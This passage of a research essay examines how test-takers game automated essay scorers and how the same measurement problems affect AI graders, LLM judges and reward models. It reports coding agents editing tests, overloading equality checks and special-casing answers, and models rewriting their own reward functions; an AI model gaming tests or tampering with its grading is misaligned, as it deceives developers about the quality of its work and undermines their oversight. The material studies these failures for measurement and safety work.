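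Nguyen's theory of test-wiseness leaves more room for a general skill than the questionnaire does. It has three components: knowing strategies, using them, and metacognition, which means monitoring one's own progress and judging which strategy suits the present question. She gives the example of an imaginary student who learns that grammatical clues may turn up in a classroom test but not in a standardized one, and who stops during a test to ask herself whether to reread the options or eliminate some. Two students could know the same tricks and differ greatly in this judgment. The questionnaire covers the strategies that people know and say they use, but not how well they choose among them, which is probably the part of test-wiseness most likely to carry over to an unfamiliar test.

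## What happens when test-takers learn to exploit the scorer?

An essay question has no options to compare, so most of the clues in the taxonomy of test-wiseness disappear, but a test-taker can exploit a marker's habits as well as a question writer's. The marker is now often a computer program. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the TOEFL, has used one of the best known, e-rater, since 1999 (Attali and Burstein, 2006, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*). Such programs make the problem easier to study, because researchers can change one thing in an essay and compare the scores of the two versions.

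### How an automated essay scorer works

Ellis Batten Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer of his day couldn't judge writing directly. As Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Page distinguished a "trin", an intrinsic quality that a teacher cares about, from a "prox", a measurable variable that should approximate it. Good diction, for example, is a trin. A computer can't recognize it, but can count the words that aren't on a list of common ones, which students with good diction probably use more often. Perelman prefers the plainer terms construct and proxy.

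E-rater works on the same principle. ETS starts with a large set of essays that people have marked, and software converts each essay into a few numbers, called features. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists nine features for the version in use in 2014. They cover errors in grammar, usage and mechanics; correct use of prepositions and set phrases; sentence variety; word length; word rarity; organization; and development. According to Perelman, e-rater calculates organization and development from the number of discourse elements in an essay, roughly its paragraphs, and their average length.

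Linear regression then finds the weights that bring the features as close as possible to the human marks:

predicted mark = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

To score a new essay, the program computes its features and applies the same formula. Developers usually judge a scorer by its agreement with human markers, as Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) note in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, an ETS patent. This is close to Guilford's old standard of correlation with an outside criterion. A scorer can easily meet this standard on essays by people who weren't trying to exploit the program, but that is little evidence of how it will score essays by people who are.

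### When writers aim at the proxy

Length is the simplest example. In a timed exam, students who write well usually write more, so a regression on honest essays tends to give length a positive weight. If that weight is half a mark per 100 words, a student who pastes in a second copy of a 100-word paragraph gains half a mark, although the essay is no better. The weight was accurate for the honest essays because length correlated with quality in them, but adding words doesn't in itself improve an essay.

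Suppose quality accounts for half the variance in essay length, and unrelated things such as typing speed account for the rest. Length then correlates with quality at 0.71. If some students, good and bad alike, start padding their essays, and padding adds as much variance as quality does, the correlation falls to 0.58. If everyone fills the word limit, all the essays have the same length, and length no longer indicates anything about quality.

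Perelman compares this to judging people by their bookshelves. Someone with a large home library is probably well read, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

Length is partly relevant, since developing an argument takes words. Powers (2005), in *Wordiness*, reviewed the relationship between length and quality and suggested studies of how far length threatens the validity of essay scores. The most direct approach is to add words without adding content.

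### Construct-irrelevant response strategies

ETS researchers call tactics like padding construct-irrelevant response strategies, because they raise the score without showing more of what the test is meant to measure. Higgins and colleagues describe them as changes that are made to get a higher automated score but "do not improve upon the actual content of the response".

Exploiting the scorer overlaps with test-wiseness, but some test-wise behavior, such as managing time well, helps students show what they know. A student who uses a clue to find the answer to a multiple-choice question has at least chosen the correct option, whereas a worthless essay can get a high mark if the scorer misjudges it.

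Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked specialists in writing, language and computing to submit essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers marked the same essays. According to a summary by the National Council of Teachers of English, the readers were within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within a point of the readers only 65% of the time. The specialists found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got the top mark of 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers. ETS later added flags that send essays with this kind of repetition straight to human raters, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in a chapter with the same title.

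Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, tested a less conspicuous strategy, in which a student memorizes a list of impressive synonyms and substitutes them during the exam. To imitate this, they took essays from the GRE, an ETS admission test for graduate school, and had software replace up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score and that only a fraction of scores went up.

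Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a student with a good memory could change many more. His objection seems right. The experiment is good evidence that swapping in a few long words does little for most essays' scores, but it doesn't show how swapping in many would affect them.

### Nonsense that scores well

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates spent four weeks building the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces fluent gibberish full of rare words. A typical sentence is "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." He submitted 19 pairs of these essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. The scores ranged from 4 to 6 on a six-point scale, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit.

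Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A newer version with extra features gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still far higher than the essays deserved.

The study also suggests why. On the feature for word rarity, the BABEL essays didn't overlap with genuine student essays. A human reader would suspect something was wrong from such strange vocabulary, but e-rater's formula combines the feature values without checking whether they are plausible for a real essay. Rare words and correct spelling raise an essay's score even if its sentences are meaningless.

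These essays would probably have scored lower in a real exam. In high-stakes tests such as the GRE, when e-rater's score is far from a human rater's, the essay goes to expert raters and ETS typically discards the e-rater score.

Cahill and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a classifier trained to recognize BABEL essays from e-rater's features. It separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without error. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, by the study's task-by-task count (the abstract gives 76, the number for one task). Human raters had given 89 of the 90 a score of 1 or less or judged them impossible to score.

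Perelman replied that this solved a problem that didn't exist, since nobody can run the BABEL Generator in an exam room. Students can still memorize long words and pad their paragraphs, and he thought the classifier would almost certainly miss their essays. Cahill and colleagues partly concede this, writing that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to identify.

Their second remedy was to measure more of the construct. They calculated how closely the words of an essay are related in meaning, on average. On four of the five exam tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive genuine ones. On the fifth, in which students compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. This measure is a cruder detector of BABEL essays than the classifier, but readers care whether an essay is coherent, so it has a better chance of working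 against other kinds of nonsense.

### Memorized text

Test-takers can memorize shell language, the sentences that introduce, connect and conclude an argument whatever its subject, and reuse it in their essays. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) ran a program for detecting shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays and used the results to select essays for a second marking. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores, but the essays got lower marks the second time, so the original scoring had been more lenient.

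Some test-takers now memorize nearly the whole essay. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes templates used on the Pearson Test of English, another exam with automated scoring. One begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge" and continues in that style to the conclusion, with gaps for the topic. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies promote such templates as a sure way to get a high score.

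Pearson built a detector that measures how much of each response matches neither a list of known templates nor the wording of the question. In a test on 106 responses, it flagged 32 of the 55 that experts had labeled as heavily templated and none of the others.

After Pearson put the detector into use, its detection rate steadily fell. When the researchers looked at recent responses and social media, they found that test-takers had switched to new templates rather than giving them up. Online, people were warning each other that the "algorithm had changed". Detections jumped each time the detector was updated, then declined again.

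Most of these test-takers didn't need to understand the scorer, because coaches and forums worked out what it currently rewarded and everyone else could memorize the result. The advice also improved, with online videos increasingly telling viewers that a template alone wouldn't earn a high score and that they should address the question, fill its gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes. As the easy tricks stopped working, some of the coaching came to resemble English lessons.

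### Measuring susceptibility in advance

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argued that developers should assess the risk of gaming before they put a scorer into use. Their method starts with a set of real answers and the scores that the program gives them. The developers then alter every answer as a gaming writer might, for example by repeating it or adding words from the question, and have the program score the altered answers. The difference is the score lift:

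score lift = average score of altered answers − average score of original answers

If three answers score 2, 3 and 4 before the change and 3, 3 and 5 after it, the average lift is two-thirds of a point. Each answer is compared with its own earlier version, so the result doesn't depend on whether good writers tend to write long answers. Agreement with human marks can't separate quality from length in this way.

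The ETS patent describes a test of three scoring programs on ten questions. The researchers altered each answer by repeating it up to two extra times, adding as many as 30 words from the question, adding as many as 30 academic-sounding words, or combining these changes. For one program, the most effective combination raised the average score by more than a point on four questions. Repetition contributed little to this, since two extra copies raised that program's scores by only 0.18 points on average. Adding words from the question raised scores at least somewhat on all three programs. Higgins and Heilman, who also tested three programs, concluded that nobody can estimate a program's susceptibility from its design alone.

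Picking the best of many combinations will slightly overstate that combination's effect, because it came out on top partly by luck. More seriously, the method covers only the strategies that someone thinks to test. Pearson could have checked every template it knew and still missed one that appeared a month later.

### A scorer built on language models

The same before-and-after comparison also works for auditing language-model judges. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, applied it to a scorer for a test of personal and professional skills, such as teamwork. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write how the people in it should act. A language model checks each answer for relevant features, such as suggestions for resolving the conflict, and a regression converts these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh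 and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, altered 545 answers from 318 students and rescored them.

| Change to the answers | Average score | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Matched to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
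| Matched to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition lowered the scores given by Walsh and Ivan's scorer, whereas an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi found that it raised another system's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Spelling also had little effect on the scores from Walsh and Ivan's scorer. When they corrupted characters at random, scores hardly changed until about a third of the characters were wrong.

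The stock sentence did help a little, raising scores by an average of 0.17 points. It promised to approach the situation "in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", which is arguably somewhat relevant to the skills being tested. The standard deviation of scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, a larger drop than with any of the other added text, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. If so, the average understates how much the sentence helps the students most likely to use it.

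Answers to the wrong question lost a lot of marks, but 65% of those paired with a question about a different skill still scored above the minimum. Answers paired with the wrong question about the same skill averaged 2.38. A student whose own answer would score lower than that might do better by memorizing a strong answer about teamwork and using it for every teamwork question.

Walsh and Ivan tested one scorer on one low-stakes test, with only one stock sentence. They point out that scorers built on less capable models may be less robust to spelling errors. They chose each change in advance. They didn't combine stock sentences, search for the ones that raised scores most, or let students revise their answers after seeing a score. Test-takers and their coaches do all of these things when enough depends on the result, so the study's encouraging results on old tricks are little evidence of how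 a scorer would handle new ones.

### Human raters

Human marks, the usual standard for judging automated scoring programs, also contain irrelevant variance, and neat handwriting is only one source of it. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which human raters gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors, and they suggest that automated scoring may have an advantage where spelling is irrelevant.

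Raters also differ in severity. A common way to estimate this is the many-facet Rasch model, which in its simplest form treats the chance of a higher mark as depending on

ability − task difficulty − rater severity

If enough raters mark the same or linked sets of answers, testers can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it. Zhai, Haudek and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment*, used this kind of model on a video-based assessment of science teachers and also checked whether raters' scoring depended on the classroom scenario. Neither effect added much irrelevant variance when teachers analyzed students' thinking, but both did when teachers analyzed how to respond to students. Correcting for severity doesn't remove the scenario effect, because the same rater may be harsh about one scenario and generous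 about another.

People and programs also make different mistakes on the same essays. In a 2018 study that Barkaoui and Woodworth describe, e-rater seemed less severe than human raters on language errors and put too much weight on organization and development. Perelman cites ETS research from 2012 in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. One explanation the researchers offered was that coaching schools there taught students to memorize large chunks of text. A human rater may recognize such text as somewhat off topic, while e-rater gives credit for its grammar and structure. E-rater also gave African American test-takers lower scores than human raters did, possibly because it detects nonstandard verb forms well.

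Human raters aren't especially good at spotting memorized text in a single essay. Samant and colleagues found that raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognized it only after seeing nearly identical wording several times. In one set of 4,000 responses, two readings agreed only 77% of the time on whether a response was templated.

A test-taker usually doesn't know who will mark the essay, so they can't easily exploit one marker's peculiarities, and averaging several markers' scores reduces the effect of any one marker. A program applies the same formula to everyone, so a trick that works in a practice test will probably work in the exam until the developers change the program. Programs can also pick up biases from human markers. If most of the markers overrate long essays, a program trained on their marks will too. Its marks will then agree with theirs partly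 because both reward length, so the agreement is weak evidence that either measures writing quality.

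## Which parts of an AI reward measure the grader rather than the task?

A reward measures the grader to the extent that it depends on the grader's habits and oversights rather than on how well a response does the task. This happens when an essay-scoring program gives extra marks for rare words, or when a language-model judge gives extra points for a confident tone. Terms from testing can describe both cases, although some fit AI training better than others.

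### Matching the terms

In a test, students answer an author's questions, and a scorer turns the answers into a number that represents the construct. In AI training, a policy responds to tasks, and a grader turns the responses into a reward. An environment designer, who may be a person or a team, creates the tasks by writing the instructions, supplying the files and tools the model can use, and deciding what the grader will look at.

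Researchers have already made some of these matches. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats AI benchmark scores and training rewards as one measurement problem, in which a proxy can drift from its target. This pairs the construct with the quality that developers intend. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) pairs the grader with a scorer. Reward models and metrics for evaluating generated text both score the quality of a text, although the two fields rarely cite each other. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that a reward model is the only measure of quality available during training. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the phrase "construct-irrelevant variance" to language models that rate people's writing, and Walsh and Ivan use nearly the same phrase.

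The analogies between test-taker and policy and between test author and environment designer are extrapolations from these works, and they fit less closely.

| Educational testing | AI training | Origin of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Intended quality of the work | Ulurmak and Kurban |
| Scorer | Grader | Gehrmann |
| Test-taker | Policy | Extrapolation |
| Test author | Environment designer | Extrapolation |

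A student usually takes an exam once or twice, whereas a policy may produce many responses to the same task and keeps changing during training. Testers worry about irrelevant differences between people. In training, differences between responses to the same task matter most, because training favors the higher-scoring responses. A judge that gives every response two undeserved points does not change how those responses compare.

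Students exploit the exam writer's mistakes on multiple-choice exams and mostly the marker's habits on essay exams. AI training can involve both. A designer who leaves the answer key in a folder that the model can open has made an exam writer's mistake, while a judge's preference for confident prose is like a marker's habit. Unit tests are harder to classify because the designer often writes them and they also do the grading.

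### Unchecked requirements, irrelevant features and tampering

A reward has construct underrepresentation when the grader doesn't check some of the task's requirements, such as a program's speed or security, and construct irrelevance when the grader gives or deducts points for something that isn't a requirement. In the three-part equation for a score, the construct part omits the unchecked requirements, and the irrelevant part includes the judge's preference for confident answers.

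Tampering is different because it changes the grading itself. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository, or folder of code, that the agent leaves behind. An agent that can edit the repository may be able to edit the tests, much as a student might change her mark in the teacher's gradebook. A student who picks the longest option because it is usually correct still gets a mark that depends on her answer, whereas successful tampering makes the score the same whatever the answer. On Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity, the test then stops measuring anything, because differences in quality no longer cause differences in scores.

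Real exploits can fall on either side of this line. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks altered so that they cannot be passed honestly, but according to *Truthgate*, leading models often pass anyway. Some edit the tests, which is plainly tampering. Others overload the comparison operator, redefining "equal" so that the program's output counts as equal to whatever the test expects. This has much the same effect as editing the test file, though the file is unchanged. Others use special-casing, like the program that stored answers for five particular lists, which leaves the grading intact and exploits its narrow coverage.

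Models seem to rewrite the reward itself much more rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, but in less than 1% of attempts. According to the review, the training conditions were artificial and may not arise naturally.

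### Two programs

Suppose a programming task has ten equally important requirements, and a program's quality is the number it meets. Tests check six of them and award one point for each one met. A judge reads the programmer's description of the program and adds up to two points for the description's content and up to two for a confident tone.

Program A meets five of the six tested requirements and all four untested ones, and its description is plain. Program B meets all six tested requirements but none of the untested ones, and its description is confident. Both descriptions earn full points for content.

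| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested requirements met | 5 | 6 |
| Untested requirements met | 4 | 0 |
| Judge's points for content | 2 | 2 |
| Judge's points for tone | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 7 | 10 |
| Quality | 9 | 6 |

B scores three points higher than A, although A meets three more requirements. The gap between their scores is therefore off by six points. Four of those points come from requirements that A met without getting credit, and two come from tone.

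The developers could stop the judge from rewarding tone, add tests for the other four requirements, or do both.

| Repair | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | B |
| Tone only | 7 | 8 | B |
| Coverage only | 11 | 10 | A |
| Both | 11 | 8 | A |

If the judge stops rewarding tone but the tests still miss some requirements, the worse program still scores higher. Testing every requirement without changing the judge puts the better program ahead, but by one point instead of three, and that result is partly luck. A third program, C, that meets eight requirements and has a confident description would score 12 under this scheme and beat A, which meets nine. With both repairs, C scores 10 and ranks below A. If two programs do equally well on the untested requirements, correcting the judge's preference for tone would be enough. Which repair matters more depends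 on how the responses differ, so a developer can't work it out from the grading scheme alone.

Neither repair prevents tampering. Suppose program D doesn't work at all but overwrites the tests so that they all pass. It gets six points for the tests and two for its description's confident tone, but none for content. Its starting score of 8 already beats A. After both repairs it loses the points for tone but passes ten tests instead of six, so its score rises to 10. To prevent tampering, the developers need to put the tests where the program can't change them.

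### Evidence that judges reward irrelevant features

Studies of judges usually change an irrelevant feature of one of two answers and check whether the verdict changes. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language-model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by 0.40 to 0.76 for four of the judges and by 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare a small sample of 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

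The judges differed more on length. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to choose the longer one. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter one. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off partway. A judge that ignored length completely could miss real differences like this one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must respond to changes in quality as well as ignore irrelevant changes.

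Contreras (June 2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 language models. Three judges rated all the responses for verbosity, among other things, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Verbosity mainly meant unrequested additions such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so a long answer wasn't necessarily verbose. Across the 25 models, the average number of words per response correlated at 0.87 with the judges' verbosity ratings and at 0.44 with the human ratings. Contreras interprets the difference as an example of judges' known length bias.

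The difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The human verbosity scores had a reliability of only 0.31, and dividing by the square root of the reliability, the usual correction for random error, raises the human figure from 0.44 to about 0.79. The judges' figure would also rise, but probably by less, since they rated many more responses, so much of the gap could be noise in the human ratings. The ratings are also of wordiness, and a judge could rate longer answers as wordier without giving them better marks.

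Some biases have faded in newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven judges, five of them 2026 models. They counted how many verdicts changed when they altered a prompt, then subtracted the number that changed when they resent the same prompt. On this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Padding the better answer now counted against it with all five newer judges. But the effects of emotional tone and invented citations had not weakened.

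Not all of these effects are clearly errors. A judge may be right to turn against an answer with an implausible citation. The language model that wrote the emotional versions may also have made some answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, as one would expect if some rewrites changed more than the tone.

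Counting changed verdicts can also understate the problem for training, where the reward is often a number. The same study tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of a written verdict. With cues such as a claim that most people preferred one answer, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. A developer who used that probability as a reward would reward the cue even when it didn't change which answer won.

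The example of the two programs gives two points for a confident tone, which is probably too many for a strong judge on factual questions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made wrong answers sound certain and correct ones sound hesitant, and three judges still chose the correct answer 92% to 99% of the time. Adding invented citations to the wrong answers misled the judges more, and they chose correctly only 51% to 79% of the time. Tone could still matter when two answers are about equally good. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one candidate's wording more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt, and by at most 2 points under the most resistant prompt.

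Style seems to count for more when correctness is harder to check. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote correct student answers with grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, then had two models grade them with instructions not to penalize any of these. Informal language lowered essay scores by an average of 1.90 points out of 10 with one model and 1.20 with the other. The penalties were close to zero in programming and mostly small in mathematics. This is construct-irrelevant difficulty, though some of the essay penalty may be deserved, because it is hard to turn a formal essay into slang without weakening its argument, whereas a correct equation stays correct when the words around it change.

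### A judge that answered the wrong question

A judge can also answer accurately and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip. One agent in each team had the wrong destination in its instructions. A judge compared the agents' outputs with six true facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. The team's hallucination rate was the share of facts flagged, and it was meant to measure how often the agents made false claims. When the agents could read one another's outputs, the rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, as if the error had spread through the team.

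The judge counted any mention of Lisbon as a hallucination, even if an agent was pointing out the mistake by writing that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task specifies Barcelona. Rodrigues had three judges from different companies relabel the outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. Sharing outputs raised the hallucination rate by about 0.20 when every mention counted, but changed it by −0.02 when only assertions counted (95% confidence interval from −0.05 to just above zero). Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that sharing outputs had spread the error.

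The correction has weaknesses. No human has yet checked the new labels, the main comparison includes only ten trials with full sharing, and assertions rose slightly in some later trials. Even so, the difference between 0.20 and −0.02 is hard to explain unless most of the flagged statements reported someone else's error.

A more capable judge wouldn't have solved this problem, because the three new judges reproduced the original effect when Rodrigues counted mentions. The environment designer caused it by asking about contradictions when they wanted to know about false claims. The error also affected one condition much more than the other, because agents can only report a teammate's mistake if they can see it. If this hallucination rate were a training penalty, an agent could improve its reward by not reporting a teammate's mistake.

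### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The main objection to applying these terms to AI is that people disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick faced the same problem with mathematics tests. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant to a test of "mathematical power", which includes communication by definition. Messick thought the answer depends on how strong the evidence and arguments are that a source of variance is part of the construct rather than a rival explanation for the scores.

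Counting tone as part of quality can change which of two programs is better, but it doesn't always. Suppose the developers decide that users benefit from confident descriptions and count the two points for tone as part of quality. B's quality rises from 6 to 8, but A's is still 9, so the original grading still ranks them wrongly. Program C meets eight requirements and has a confident description, so its quality rises from 8 to 10 and it overtakes A.

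For chatbots, the question is often whether style is part of helpfulness. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the effect of style from the rest of a model's appeal. The usual analysis estimates a strength for each model from its wins and losses. They added the differences in style between the two answers:

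log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style coefficients × style differences)

The style features were length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The difference in length was measured relative to the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word-like units that models process) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

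This calculation estimates how the ranking would look if style were irrelevant, but it can't test that assumption. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. They also point out that length may correlate with real quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. If so, holding length constant removes some credit the model deserves.

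Other studies have the same difficulty. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts compared outputs designed to differ in quality. The better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the analysis couldn't separate a bias toward length from recognition of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but concedes that people may have good reason to prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Removing the effect of length can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections that weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

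The order in which a judge reads answers clearly has no bearing on their quality. Formatting is harder to classify, and the relevance of length depends heavily on what the user asked for. Gehrmann notes that what a reward model should measure depends partly on the application and on the policies of the organization that uses it, so two companies could reasonably disagree about tone. Irrelevance still isn't arbitrary, because each company can say in advance what it wants and check whether its grader rewards something else.

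### Do preference labels record preferences?

One way to settle the dispute is to compare the judge with human raters, assuming that their ratings are a sound standard. If human raters give credit for length, then length is relevant to that extent, and only the extra credit that a judge gives is irrelevant. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* takes this approach in a worked example with simulated data, where length correlates at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the language model's scores. It treats only the excess as bias.

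In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on rewards derived from people's judgments. They argue that many of those judgments don't express a preference the person already held. Some are non-attitudes, answers people give when asked even though they have no opinion. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People may also understand the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, so their ratings of helpfulness measure three different constructs.

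Their evidence comes from two existing collections of ratings. In one, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 20% of the pairs the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 inconsistencies involving exactly identical exchanges, they judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Since they had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

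In the other collection, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues use this to answer the objection that inconsistency is just noise, which would average out over enough ratings. If inconsistent raters are systematically more lenient, averaging won't remove their influence. However, the rating scale may explain part of the result, because harsh raters who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. The study also leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

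In testing terms, a non-attitude that varies at random is random error, while a preference that reliably changes with the wording of a prompt adds irrelevant systematic variance. Raters who understand "helpful" differently don't agree on the construct. Checking each rater's consistency won't reveal this disagreement, because each may apply their own definition consistently.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress at work may change what raters reward. If stress shifts many raters in the same direction, collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't correct the error. They have not yet tested this, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content rather than people who compare ordinary answers.

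The case against preference labels is strongest for abstract or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or appropriately neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument also matters little for judging which of two programs meets more requirements, since developers can check that by running them. It matters much more for rating how helpful the descriptions are. If the instructions don't define "helpful", each rater decides whether it includes a confident tone, and the reward model learns from a mixture of their decisions.

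## What happens to irrelevant variance when a model is trained on the score?

On an ordinary exam, irrelevant variance makes some scores too high and others too low, and these errors cancel out relative to the class average. They no longer cancel out when developers train a model on its scores, because a response can score highly either by being good or by being overrated, and training favors both kinds.

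### Picking the best of 100 responses

The simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many responses to one request and the developers keep the one with the highest score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, lists it among the ways to improve a model's output without changing the model. In a closely related training method, developers fine-tune the model on high-scoring responses.

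Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and an irrelevant part, such as a bonus for tone, with no random error. Quality and the irrelevant part are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.64 and 0.36 respectively. Both are measured from their averages, so an average response has a quality of 0 and a score of 0. Because the two parts are independent, their variances add, giving the scores a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 randomly drawn scores is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

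To divide that gain between the two parts, we need the average quality of responses with a given score. For normal variables this follows a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the parts are independent, the covariance is simply the quality variance:

average quality at a given score = (quality variance / score variance) × score

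The chosen response therefore has an expected quality of 0.64 × 2.51 = 1.61 and an expected irrelevant part of 0.36 × 2.51 = 0.90.

Selecting with this grader achieves about four-fifths of the 2.01 gain that developers would get if they could see quality directly and pick the best of 100 responses. But the chosen response's score overstates its quality by 0.90 on average, even though the grader's scores for all 100 responses were right on average.

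### When the model has mastered the task

As a model gets better at a task, its responses may differ less in quality. Suppose the quality variance shrinks to 0.04 while the irrelevant variance stays at 0.36. Quality then accounts for 10% (0.04 out of 0.40) of any further gain from selection. The table shows the effect of picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses at different stages.

| Quality variance | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in irrelevant part | Share from quality |
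|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 2.51 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 64% |
| 0.36 | 2.13 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 1.43 | 10% |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0% |

The grader's errors have the same variance in every row. The irrelevant gain still rises from 0.90 to 1.50, because there are no longer much better responses to outscore an overrated one. The model in the last row may be excellent at the task, but further selection by this grader can only teach it to produce what the grader overrates.

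With some training methods, the push toward higher scores stays just as strong when the differences are tiny. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each request, and the training procedure turns each reward into an "advantage", which determines how strongly it encourages or discourages that response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

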